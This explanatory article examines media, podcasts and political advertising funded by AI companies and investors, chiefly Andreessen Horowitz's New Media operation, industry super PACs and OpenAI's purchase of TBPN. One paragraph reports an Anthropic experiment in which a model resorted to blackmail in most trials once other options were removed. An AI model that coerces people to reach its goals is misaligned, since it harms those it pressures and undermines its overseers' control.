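# Media and advertising funded by the AI industry and its investors to promote AI

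## What is industry-funded AI media, and what does it argue?

Industry-funded media about artificial intelligence (AI) are podcasts, shows, films, newsletters and advertisements that AI companies, their investors or their executives pay for. Most of it presents AI as good for the public and heavy regulation as dangerous. It competes with safety-funded media, which donors and foundations fund to reduce the risks of AI, including the risk that people lose control of very capable systems. Each side accuses the other of buying media support.

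The best-known version of the charge against the safety camp came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" worth $1 billion. ("Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) According to Fortune, Sacks meant wealthy followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money can do the most good, and above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. In September 2026, Crozier alleged in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are behind organisations that warn about AI.

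Eight days later, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, turned the accusation back on the accusers. Johnston collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and traced much of the attack on safety advocates to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. Model Republic, which published the analysis, is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, so Johnston has a side in the dispute. The method is also limited because Johnston searched for accounts that were already promoting the attack, and their posts show who posted and when but don't establish who paid.

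### Who controls the content

A venture capital firm raises money from institutions and rich individuals and buys stakes in young companies, hoping that a few will grow enough to pay for the many that fail. A firm with large stakes in AI gains when customers and lawmakers welcome the technology. Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, is among the largest such firms in the United States. It can reach the public through owned media (channels it runs itself) or paid media (space or endorsements it buys from others). These include four kinds of operation, which differ in who decides what the audience hears and how likely the audience is to find out who those people are.

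Investor-run channels are the simplest kind. The firm employs the producers, and its partners often host. On *The Ben & Marc Show*, a16z's two founders talk to each other and to guests. In one episode, *New Media*, Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) discussed the collapse of trust in the press without anyone from the press taking part. The show is clearly a16z's own. A notice beneath the episode says that the views are the speakers' and not the firm's, and that a16z has not independently verified information from third parties, including companies in its portfolio. It also links to a list of the firm's investments. Most of this wording is there because of securities law. The notice does not mention the political campaigns on AI that the firm helps to fund.

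Programmes that an AI company owns or makes raise a harder problem because they may look like ordinary journalism or entertainment. A company can buy an existing talk show, start one, or finance a film. It may promise the makers editorial independence, meaning they can choose topics, guests and conclusions without its approval. How well that promise protects them depends on who can fire the staff and cut the budget, and viewers seldom see the contract.

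With openly labelled political advertising, the sponsor writes the message, a broadcaster or platform sells the space, and a label names the buyer. Much of this money moves through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give to them directly or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE explained in *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Leading the Future, whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the largest on the industry side. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign on issues without naming its donors. Axios called it a "dark money" organisation for that reason in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

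A label can therefore be accurate without telling viewers who funded the message. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* credited Leading the Future with disclosing all its donors, but inferred that Build American AI almost certainly has other, unnamed donors. AI safety advocates use the same legal forms. Public First Action, an AI safety 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

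Some paid content carries no advertising label and hides its sponsor. A company or its agent pays people with a following to repeat a message as if it were their own opinion. When the aim is to imitate a popular movement, the practice is called astroturfing. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified more than 80 influencers who had "likely" been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, an inference based on patterns of posting. One post did carry an advertising label, which named Build American AI.

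The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a September 2026 video that a lobbying firm had offered her a deal to warn that AI would destroy humanity, rather than promote it. The firm would not name its client and had already written the script, which specified the papers to cite and the fear to show on camera. She refused. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on who manufactures anxiety about AI, brought the story to Chinese readers but conceded that the offer had left no money trail. Hossenfelder is the only source for the story and for her broader claim that there are buyers for both pro-AI and anti-AI messages and that most such deals stay undisclosed.

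One funder can use several of these methods at once. Andreessen Horowitz runs its own channels and pays for political advertising. Build American AI runs advertisements and, according to 虎嗅网, also bought optimistic posts from creators for $5,000 each.

### The case these media make

Marc Andreessen wrote the most influential early arguments for AI. He created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and later co-founded a16z, which published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Fortune described it as a 7,000-word manifesto on how AI would improve everyone's lives (Shin, 2023). That October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended the argument from AI to technology and markets in general.

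Andreessen's June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that AI can add to the intelligence people have available and so should improve almost every part of their lives. He says thousands of social science studies have shown that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from health and income to raising children, and he credits applied intelligence with lifting humanity out of subsistence farming. The benefits he lists include a patient tutor for every child, an assistant and adviser for every adult, and a collaborator for every scientist. The studies compare people with one another and don't measure what happens when a person is given a clever machine, so they don't show that AI would bring the same gains. His conclusion doesn't really depend on them, though, because a tool that helps researchers find drugs is valuable whatever psychologists discover about intelligence.

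In the manifesto, Andreessen predicts that AI will prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. He infers that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and calls the deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented a form of murder. The language is lurid, but the point is serious. The victims of a harmful product can be identified, while people who die waiting for a cure go unnoticed, so a regulator who considers only the identifiable victims will be too cautious. However, a premature release could also kill people. The argument therefore can't establish that faster is safer without estimates of the deaths from both delay and premature release.

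On income, Andreessen rejects the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. He reasons that when technology lets a firm produce more with less, prices fall and customers have money left over. They spend it on other things, and new industries hire people to supply them. He adds that workers who use the technology produce more per hour, so competition among employers pushes up their wages to match. In the essay for a16z, he argues that if AI replaced every existing job, productivity would rise so fast that prices would fall to almost nothing and demand for new goods would explode. He says the owners of AI would not keep the gains, because they grow richest by selling to everybody. In the manifesto, he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates.

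Past technologies mostly support Andreessen's argument, but whether it holds for AI depends on how closely AI resembles them. Wages rise with productivity as long as employers still need workers, and that link weakens if machines can do both the old jobs and the new ones. Andreessen's answer is that the cycle would repeat, with consumers richer each time. He says little about how people with no wages and no shares would get money to spend, except that most things would be nearly free.

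Industry-funded media cite rivalry with China as a reason to develop AI quickly. Andreessen argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that approach along with its telecoms networks and apps. He considers Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest risk, and wants the West to build and adopt AI as fast as it can. Political groups took up this argument more readily than the others. Leading the Future announced at its launch that it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By January 2026, Sacks was warning that too much pessimism could also lose America the race (Bove, 2026).

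Competition between countries is a good reason to develop AI quickly if regulation slows one country much more than the other, and if AI is safe for whichever country develops it first. Andreessen's essay also argues that banning AI is futile because it consists of mathematics and code and, like air, will be everywhere. If he is right, no country can expect to hold a lead for long, which weakens his case for racing.

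The objection to state laws is more practical. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. A company that sells software across the country might have to follow fifty sets of rules, and the legal costs would be much harder for a firm of ten people to bear than for one with billions in revenue. Regulation would then protect the large companies it was meant to restrain. Andreessen cites the banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that were "too big to fail" grew larger. He suspected some supporters of AI rules of wanting the same result, and called them "Bootleggers" hiding behind sincere supporters, the "Baptists".

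The industry's remedy is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. Both a16z and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, which the House passed and the Senate removed. Industry groups have since asked for a "national regulatory framework", a phrase that NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, called a euphemism for blocking the enforcement of state laws. Leading the Future replies that it favours "sensible guardrails" and national rules. The objection to fifty different sets of state rules supports having a single national set, but that set could be strict. A moratorium with no accompanying federal law would also end the patchwork, but it would leave nothing in place of the state laws.

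The last theme is doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Andreessen calls the fear a category error. He argues that evolution gave animals the drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also makes a fair challenge to his opponents, who in his view offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. He accepts that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, and proposes countering this with existing law and AI built for defence.

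The toaster comparison is the weakest part of the case, because a program need not be alive to choose a harmful means to an end. In an Anthropic experiment that 虎嗅网 discussed, a model resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. The researchers had deliberately removed every legitimate alternative, and the site rightly complained that headlines left this out. The result is evidence against the claim that such behaviour cannot happen, though it is a poor measure of how often it happens in ordinary use.

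### What changed by 2026

Andreessen Horowitz still stands by the 2023 texts, though other advocates have changed the argument. It reposted its podcast episode on the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on 1 January 2026. It also re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, a conversation about the earlier essay.

Sacks gave an empirical reason to doubt catastrophe. In August 2025 he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", since five American companies were competing closely and no single model had pulled far ahead, as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). This argument is better than the toaster comparison because events could refute it, and Sacks himself allowed that the situation might change. It counts against one feared outcome, domination by a single system. It doesn't address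 misuse or the possibility that five companies in a hurry could each make the same mistake.

The economic case for AI used to be about future growth and is now about the present economy. A May 2026 headline on Fortune's page about David Sacks quotes him as saying that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". During that year's primaries, Leading the Future made a milder version of the argument to voters, stressing AI's economic benefits and encouraging people to use it, on the theory that familiarity would reduce their fear. According to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*, the group's own poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 52 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact and 36 per cent a negative one. The article also cites a Gallup finding that only 18 per cent of Americans aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

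Meanwhile the optimists lost some of their allies, and an argument that began between the industry and its critics now also divides the industry and the government. The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025, but less than a year later it gave the same office the task of reviewing models. Platformer described the reversal in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, endorsed work on ways to pace the development of the most advanced systems. Trump, however, posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax.

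The benefits of AI are the least disputed part of the argument. In *Is AI Really Taking All the Jobs?*, Gillespie (2026) asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for AI's biggest selling point. Clark gave much the same list as Andreessen: a universal teacher for each person, and gains for the economy and science. The two men's companies support opposing political groups, and they disagree about how large the dangers are and who should write the rules.

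### Paid arguments and unpaid optimists

Andreessen has an obvious interest in being believed, and he ends the June essay by promising his firm's support to the engineers who build AI. That interest is a reason to check his claims, but it isn't evidence that they are false. He questions his opponents' motives at length, but also writes that doing so is insufficient and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, applies the same rule to AI billionaires in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer distrusts almost everything they say, but believes them when they call their product dangerous.

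Many people also hold these views without being paid to. Frédéric Bastiat and Henry Hazlitt, the economists Andreessen recommends on jobs, made their case long before the AI industry existed. Johnston found several busy commentators with no known ties to the industry among the accounts that attacked AI safety in September 2026. A few were on the political left and dismissed the warnings as hype that AI companies had invented to sell their products.

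## How does a venture capital firm's media arm work?

Andreessen Horowitz has treated publicity as part of its investing business since Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009. In *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (2025), Andreessen and Torenberg recalled that the partners sometimes called the firm "a media company that monetizes via investing". They may have borrowed the line from Benedict Evans, a former analyst at the firm, whom the Columbia Journalism Review credited with a nearly identical version in *Andreessen Horowitz's new media entity is an op-ed page* (2021).

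According to *What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025), a16z's founders wanted the firm to do for technology what Hollywood's Creative Artists Agency did for film. Michael Ovitz founded that agency in 1975, when a few dozen companies controlled the business, and used it to build the careers of actors and artists. A talent agent earns a share of what the client earns and so has a reason to make the client famous. A venture firm has much the same reason to promote its companies, because it owns a share of them.

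### From courting reporters to replacing them

For its first few years, a16z relied on the press for publicity. *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026), a hostile history in the left-wing magazine The Nation, gives much of the credit for its coverage to Margit Wennmachers, who ran the firm's marketing and courted journalists. The New Yorker published a long, flattering profile of Andreessen in 2015. Futrelle writes that the firm soured on reporters soon afterwards, when they began to ask critical questions about a16z and Zenefits, one of the companies it had invested in.

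Horowitz described an earlier grievance at a staff meeting that the firm later released as a podcast episode, The a16z Show's *a16z's New Media Playbook* (2026). A newspaper (he wasn't sure whether it was the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal) had obtained the firm's early results and called its third fund terrible. Young companies take years to grow, so a year-old fund has almost nothing to report. The firm published explanations that few people noticed. Horowitz was "pretty sure" that one colleague quit because he thought the firm would not survive the article.

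By 2021, a16z had largely stopped cooperating with the media, according to the technology journalist Eric Newcomer. On 15 June of that year it opened a publication called Future, which began with more than 30 articles and invited outside experts to submit more. Its executive editor, Maggie Leung, had worked for the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and CNN. Sonal Chokshi, who oversaw all the firm's publishing, told CJR that Future would leave investigative reporting to others and publish long first-person essays. She hated the suggestion that it would be relentlessly positive about the firm's investments, and promised editors would question what rich contributors wrote.

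Wennmachers was blunter about the purpose. *Andreessen Horowitz Stops Producing Marketing Gunge at Future.com*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, recalls her saying, "We want to write about stuff we know and that we invest in." A 2021 blog post, *Andreessen Horowitz’s ‘Future’ is a media machine*, quotes her as saying that the firm was in business to make returns for its investors, and that she was trying to advance "the narrative of the pro case for the future". The 2021 post compares Future to an inflight magazine.

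Future published its last story on 5 October 2022, less than sixteen months after it opened. *Andreessen Horowitz shuts tech pub Future* (Roush, 2022) cited estimates that visits to the site fell from about 1.3 million in July to 423,000 in September. Leung and several other editors left. An unnamed person who knew the firm's strategy told the news site Insider that a16z had decided a separate brand wasn't worth the effort because its own name was already so prominent. The traffic figures suggest another explanation, that too few people wanted to read Future. Both may be true, because a new title has to build an audience from nothing, while a famous firm already has one.

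Newcomer's *Andreessen Horowitz and the 'Future' of Media*, written soon after Future launched, called the backlash against the firm's ambitions overblown. That was right about Future itself, but the firm kept publishing, moving its essays and podcasts back to its main website.

In April 2025 a16z bought Turpentine, a network of podcasts for people who work in technology, and made its founder, Erik Torenberg, a general partner, one of the senior people who choose investments. Neither side announced a price. In *Joining a16z*, Torenberg told listeners that the shows would continue and that their hosts would have more support. He already had ties to the firm, which in 2014 had backed Product Hunt, where he worked earlier in his career. He and Andreessen had since invested in several of the same companies, including Replit, which makes AI tools for writing software.

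In a 2025 job advertisement, a16z also sought someone to run a network of "externally created but strategically aligned podcasts". Outside hosts would keep their creative independence and share revenue with the firm, and the new manager would recruit shows that fitted "a16z's editorial vision". With this kind of funding, the funder picks people who already agree with it, so it has little need to tell them what to say. The network as a whole would favour the firm's views even if a host could truthfully claim complete freedom.

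Monitoring the Situation (MTS), named after an internet joke about people who follow the news compulsively, began as an ordinary in-house programme. In an October episode, *Marc Andreessen on the State of Film and Hollywood*, Andreessen, Boyle and Torenberg (2025) discussed what had gone wrong with films. On 20 April 2026, MTS became a round-the-clock stream on X, Elon Musk's social network, where hosts react to headlines and interview guests. Axios' *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* (2026) reported that a16z funded the new version, with backing from several angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies).

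Andreessen presented MTS as an aid to "sense-making" in erratic times. Sceptics called it a well-funded stream of investors switching between browser tabs. A reviewer for UnHerd (2026) watched the early broadcasts, found technical faults and rambling conversation, and doubted that watching other people scroll through X offered anything more than scrolling through it oneself. Two months later, a16z published figures for its channels but gave none for MTS.

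### What the New Media team does

Torenberg's purchase led to a larger reorganisation. In mid-2025 a16z set up a team called New Media, which works mainly for the firm's portfolio companies. In a June 2026 post marking New Media's first year, a16z described the team's work as "go-direct as a service", where going direct means addressing the public without a journalist in between.

The service starts before the firm invests. Good founders can often choose among investors, so a16z partners pitch the firm to them, listing what it will do in the first week. According to a16z, competitors call this the "Bear Hug". Publicity is now one of the main things the firm offers.

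Founders who accept can use an in-house studio. Its video team makes launch films, a couple of minutes long, in which a founder explains a company and its product. One client was World Labs, a company led by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose product Marble generates three-dimensional scenes. Four weeks before Marble's release, the team proposed filming the announcement on a stage of LED screens, with Marble producing the scenery as the cameras ran. It also made a documentary about the shoot, organised an event and introduced World Labs to visual effects influencers. Other members of the team edit essays by founders and the firm's partners, which may be about the company or a broader subject, such as how AI is changing work.

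The firm then distributes the results through channels it owns. In June 2026 it reported a million followers on X, 160,000 followers on Instagram, a daily email newsletter with 250,000 subscribers, and a podcast with a million downloads a month. By November 2025 it was releasing five podcast episodes a week, or about 22 a month, so a million downloads would average roughly 45,000 per episode, and fewer if people also download old ones. That is a respectable audience for a business podcast, but not a mass one. Future, which the firm abandoned, had more visits in July 2022 than the podcast now has monthly downloads, although a visit may last a few seconds and an episode an hour.

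Horowitz told the staff meeting that the firm's audience is "founders, not the world", and that he would rather reach 90 per cent of founders than 4 per cent of everybody. Andreessen added that although TikTok and Instagram have far more users, X matters because the people who work out ideas and policies on subjects such as AI spend their days there. If Andreessen is right, the channels could influence investors, engineers and officials while most voters never hear of them, and follower counts would be a poor measure of that influence.

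For a launch, the team releases everything at once. Torenberg and colleagues call this a "timeline takeover" and offer to help a company "win the internet for a day" with a video, an interview, an essay and a burst of posts. The hurry follows from Andreessen's view that a successful post spreads for about 12 hours, fades over the next 24, and is forgotten after 36 because something else has replaced it. A launch spread over several weeks would outlast the attention it attracted. The team also approaches newspapers when a story there would help.

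Some staff, whom the firm calls "forward deployed", work temporarily inside a portfolio company. They join before a launch, run it with the company's employees and teach those employees how to run the next one. Torenberg told the staff meeting that companies kept trying to hire these people away, which gave the firm the idea of training more. About 2,000 people applied for the first New Media Fellowship, and the firm chose 65. By February 2026 it had hired two of them. Torenberg and colleagues expected many fellows to stay at portfolio companies and rise to influential positions. Another motive, according to the June 2026 post, is that some fellows may later start companies, and a16z would like to know them before they come looking for money.

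Almost all the evidence that this works comes from a16z and its clients. The firm's service page, *Go-Direct as a Service*, quotes founders who praise the team, including Li and the head of Ideogram, an AI image company, who called its launch the strongest it had ever had. Founders have little to gain from publicly criticising one of their own investors. In the June 2026 post, the firm says startups have gained tens of millions of dollars in contract value and doubled their number of job applicants, but it doesn't name the companies or compare them with similar ones that launched without help. Torenberg's favourite example at the staff meeting was the founder of Applied Intuition, who had never posted on X and whose first post got about 4,000 likes. The likes show that the post got attention, but sales figures would be needed to show anything more.

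### How publicity becomes profit

When a venture fund sells its stakes at a profit, the firm that runs it keeps a share of the profit, often 20 per cent, called carried interest or "carry".

Good publicity or favourable rules could make money for the firm by raising the value of companies its funds have invested in. Suppose a fund owns 10 per cent of a company worth $5 billion, a stake worth $500 million. If good publicity, or a decision by lawmakers not to pass a costly rule, raises the company's value by 10 per cent, the stake gains $50 million. A 20 per cent share of that profit would give the firm $10 million, and the fund's investors would get the other $40 million. The firm advertised a podcast manager's job with a salary of up to $424,000, so $10 million would cover the top salary for 23 years.

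The gain is only on paper until the fund sells, and the price may fall before then. A firm also usually has to return its investors' original money before it collects any carry. The first step is the weakest, because nobody can tell how much of a 10 per cent rise came from a podcast rather than a good product or a rising market. But a firm can justify the spending without knowing this. If a campaign costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of producing that $10 million, it is worth $2 million on average, twice its cost.

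Rules can matter more than news because they affect many companies at once, while a launch video helps only one. If the same hypothetical fund held ten such stakes and a change in AI law raised the value of all ten by 10 per cent, the fund would gain $500 million, and the firm's share would be $100 million. Rival investors would also gain without paying for the campaign to change the law, so every firm has a reason to leave the campaign to others. A firm with very large holdings has the least reason to do so, because its own gain may cover the whole cost.

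The firm talks more about reputation than share prices. In another episode of The a16z Show, Horowitz said that if he had to name one thing the firm accumulates over time, it would be reputation, and Andreessen said young companies can borrow it when they most need it. A famous investor's approval helps a startup hire engineers and win its first large customers. It may also help attract the next round of investors, who set a new price for the company, so fame can raise a company's value on paper before it has sold much.

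The people who run the media share these incentives. a16z (2026) describes Torenberg as a general partner who works on investing and also runs the firm's marketing. The podcast manager's job came with eligibility for the carry programme. A newspaper normally keeps its advertising staff separate from its reporters so that an advertiser can't easily buy a story. a16z has no such separation, and it presents this to founders as an advantage, since investor and founder both profit when the company does well. The arrangement does help founders, but it gives listeners who want a frank opinion of the company reason for caution. Torenberg told colleagues that the aim was to "king make our companies", and he described one of them, Flock Safety, as heroic.

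### Selling companies and arguing about policy

Promoting a company differs from promoting a policy, even when the same people do both. A launch video is meant to persuade viewers to buy a product or apply for a job, and if the product is bad, they will find out. A successful argument against regulating AI changes the law for everyone, including people who never heard the argument and will never use the product.

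*The Little Tech Agenda*, which Andreessen and Horowitz published in July 2024, calls American supremacy in technology, and the part startups play in it, "a first class political issue on par with any other". That month they explained on their podcast why they were supporting Donald Trump for president. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) recounts their complaints about the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and competition. Masnick thinks they revealed more when they took offense that President Biden hadn't met them and that Gary Gensler, who regulated the securities markets, had ignored at least six requests. He concludes that they wanted access more than any policy, and he doubts their concern for small companies because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

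The same episode also counts in a16z's favor, because the firm's founders told listeners that it was the world's largest cryptocurrency investor. Anyone who heard them attack the regulator knew they had money at stake.

The firm regularly publishes arguments about AI policy on its channels. The hosts of MTS interviewed Horowitz about what a16z called "The Fight Over Open Source AI", a dispute over whether companies should be free to publish their models for anyone to download. Another interview was titled "The Case Against an AI Pause". *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) covers both the firm's spending on AI politics and 18 of its investments, including AI companion apps that Johnston links to suicide and to disturbing behaviour towards children. Johnston picked the most notorious cases, so they don't represent the whole portfolio, but they are examples of businesses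 that stricter rules could hurt.

Much of what the firm publishes is both marketing and advocacy. An essay in which a founder predicts how AI will change office work advertises the founder's company and also makes a case that might persuade lawmakers. Wennmachers linked the two aims in 2021, saying that the firm makes money by investing in the future, so it wants people to think well of the future.

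### How often critics appear

Nobody seems to have published a count of the critics who appear on a16z's shows, and the available evidence comes from lists of episodes. The page for a16z's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), an interview about the launch of MTS, listed five later interviews by the network's hosts. Three were about the dangers of AI or the debate over them. One of these was with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that people could lose control of a very capable AI. In the other two, Eddy Lazzarin argued against a pause, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued that the language of AI safety "is destroying the debate".

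MTS gives time to a thinker who takes catastrophe seriously. Two of the three interviews took the side the firm favours, but five recommended interviews are too few to establish a proportion. The titles also don't show how hard the hosts pressed their guests. A better test would be to record each guest's position in every episode on AI policy over a year and count the questions that challenged it.

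When Andreessen is the guest, the firm presents fear of AI as an error for him to correct. a16z told listeners in its summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) that he traces many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. The conversation did cover cybersecurity and automation, which people have specific worries about.

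The firm also says openly that it isn't trying to stage debates. Its June 2026 post quoted at length from an essay by a friend, Anu, who defines "insider media" as programmes that insiders make for one another while the public looks on. Anu accepts that outsiders will call this an echo chamber, but says the audience comes to be close to the insiders. The firm agreed with most of this, adding only that the circle of insiders can keep growing. A shortage of hostile guests is not a failing on that view, but listeners who want to hear objections to a16z's views on AI will usually have to look elsewhere.

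### The firm's defence, and its disclaimers

Andreessen defends going direct by arguing that the old arrangement was worse. He told the staff meeting that chief executives spent decades on stage taking care to say nothing, while the public heard only from a brand. He called that "inherently deceptive" because people make a company's decisions, and argued that it is better for those in charge to explain themselves at length. Horowitz added that most public figures who got into trouble in the past had been misunderstood and could never reach enough people to correct the mistake. In *The New Rules of Media*, Andreessen, Horowitz and colleagues (2026) recommended the same approach to founders at a conference that June.

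This argument has considerable merit. A founder who talks for ninety minutes reveals more than one who gives a reporter a single sentence, and a listener to The a16z Show will almost certainly notice that it belongs to the firm. If Horowitz's account of the leaked results is accurate, the firm was hurt by an error that it could now correct within a day through its own channels.

However, a firm that can correct false stories can also bury true ones. Horowitz said that if the firm had a real problem, he and Andreessen could appear on 30 podcasts, talk about something more interesting, and "erase that from everybody's memory very quickly". He called this flooding the zone and said the firm was already doing it. Andreessen similarly said that people now survive media crises by making sure some other post goes viral, and neither man limited the method to false stories.

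David Morris, a former Fortune writer whom CJR quoted in 2021, warned that companies able to reach the public directly would become harder to question. He gave the example of Tesla, which had disbanded its public relations department in 2020, leaving reporters with nobody to call. He was concerned that Tesla's shareholders might miss bad news, but the same concern applies to people who want to know how an AI company tests its products.

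The firm's other defence is that it is open about its interests. At the end of the 48-minute staff meeting episode, a speaker tells the audience that the programme isn't investment advice, that a16z and its affiliates "may" have investments in the companies discussed, and that the details are on a web page. Torenberg had already called the companies he praised "our companies", so the audience knew the firm had a stake in them. When nobody mentions a stake during the conversation, listeners learn only that there may be a conflict, and they have to look up each company to find out.

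A listener who checks a16z's list of investments and doesn't find a company there can't conclude that the firm has no stake in it. In a notice on its website, a16z explains that the list leaves out companies that haven't given the firm permission to name them, as well as certain publicly traded cryptocurrencies. The firm also states in the notice that it "is acting in its own financial interest" in cryptocurrency projects, but it includes no similar statement about AI.

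The notice's claim that all views belong to the speakers is reasonable when a guest is talking, but harder to accept when the two founders and the head of marketing are explaining the firm's strategy to its employees.

The written notice for "The Case Against an AI Pause" leads to an incomplete list of companies. A listener who wants to know what a16z would lose if governments paused AI won't find how much of each company the firm owns or which of them a pause would harm. Many people will never reach the notice. The New Media team recommends pairing an hour-long conversation with clips of about a minute, and these clips will normally lack the spoken disclaimer because it comes in the last minute of the recording.

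### Other investors' podcasts

The Peak's *Silicon Valley is building its own media ecosystem* placed Andreessen Horowitz's MTS in a growing group of shows that are friendly to technology companies and increasingly owned by them. The best known is TBPN, which OpenAI bought in April 2026. Investors host several others.

On *All-In*, four investors discuss business and politics, mostly with one another. One of them, David Sacks, kept appearing while he advised President Trump on AI, so listeners were hearing from someone who was both an investor and a government official. On *Possible*, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and his co-host Aria Finger discuss what could go right with new technology. Hoffman is a partner at the venture firm Greylock and an early backer of OpenAI. He shares much of Andreessen's optimism about AI but opposes his choice of president.

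These shows also exchange guests. Jack Altman, an investor and the brother of OpenAI's chief executive, interviewed Andreessen for his podcast *Uncapped* in June 2025, and a16z then published the conversation on its site (Andreessen and Altman, 2025). The subjects included the media's power and AI as a test for Western civilisation. Someone who followed both programmes would have heard the same argument twice from what appeared to be two sources.

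Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, the hosts of *No Priors*, invest in AI companies, as a16z's partners do, but they have still given at least one prominent safety advocate a full episode. Most of their guests are founders and researchers who build AI. In March 2025 they interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI.

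## What happens when an AI company owns the show or makes the film?

Investors who host their own podcasts can invite whomever they like. John Coogan and Jordi Hays had the same freedom at TBPN, a daily talk show about technology, before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bought it on 2 April 2026. OpenAI promised that they could still choose their guests, but they now work for a company they often have to cover.

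TBPN stands for Technology Business Programming Network. Coogan and Hays, both former entrepreneurs and investors, broadcast live for three hours every weekday. They cover funding rounds and executive hirings much as *SportsCenter*, an American sports news programme, covers results and transfers. Before the sale, their guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

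### What OpenAI paid for

TBPN had a small audience of about 70,000 viewers per episode across all platforms, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by The Decoder, an AI news site. Net Influencer counted 58,000 YouTube subscribers. Eleven people worked on the show. It earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and made a profit without outside investors, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. For 2026, Axios gave a target of $15 million, while Tubefilter's *TBPN makes millions by covering Silicon Valley like ‘SportsCenter’* (2026) had the show on track for $30 million. Both relied on the Journal. The lower figure is probably older, since TBPN had hired a president, Dylan Abruscato, to help reach it.

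Neither side disclosed the price, but Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) put it in the reported "low hundreds of millions". If OpenAI paid $200 million for TBPN, that was 40 times the show's 2025 revenue, or nearly $3,000 for each viewer of an average episode. The software company HubSpot paid roughly $27 million for The Hustle, a business newsletter, in 2021, according to Memorandum. OpenAI can't have wanted TBPN for its income, because it planned to wind down the advertising. A price of $200 million would be less than 0.2 per cent of the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised.

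Fidji Simo, the executive who led the purchase, explained it in a message to staff that OpenAI (2026) published the same day. She wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us", because OpenAI was driving such a large change in technology. She said the company had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about AI, centred on the people who build and use it. In her view, TBPN had already done this, so buying the show made more sense than imitating it.

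Journalists saw the TBPN deal as a way for OpenAI to improve its public image. The Information reported that the deal followed a series of public relations stumbles. It also surprised OpenAI's staff, whom Simo had just told to stop chasing "side quests". Some thought the news was a late April Fools' joke. Shontell (2026), Fortune's editor-in-chief, wrote that OpenAI had struggled with its image for more than a year and that TBPN could help. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who now oversees the show, told Semafor that a big focus was giving the hosts the resources to reach more people.

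Simo's reasons and the journalists' are compatible. A company can sincerely believe that the public would think better of AI if it heard more from the people who build it. But a conversation centred on those builders will tend to leave out people who lose work to AI or live beside a data centre, even if nobody tells the hosts to exclude them.

### The covenant and the chain of command

Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. The hosts announced on Substack that an "Editorial Independence Covenant" would limit OpenAI's influence on coverage, as Tubefilter reported. "We can say whatever we want because we're live," Coogan told viewers. Altman posted that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, and that he would probably help with that by making some stupid decisions.

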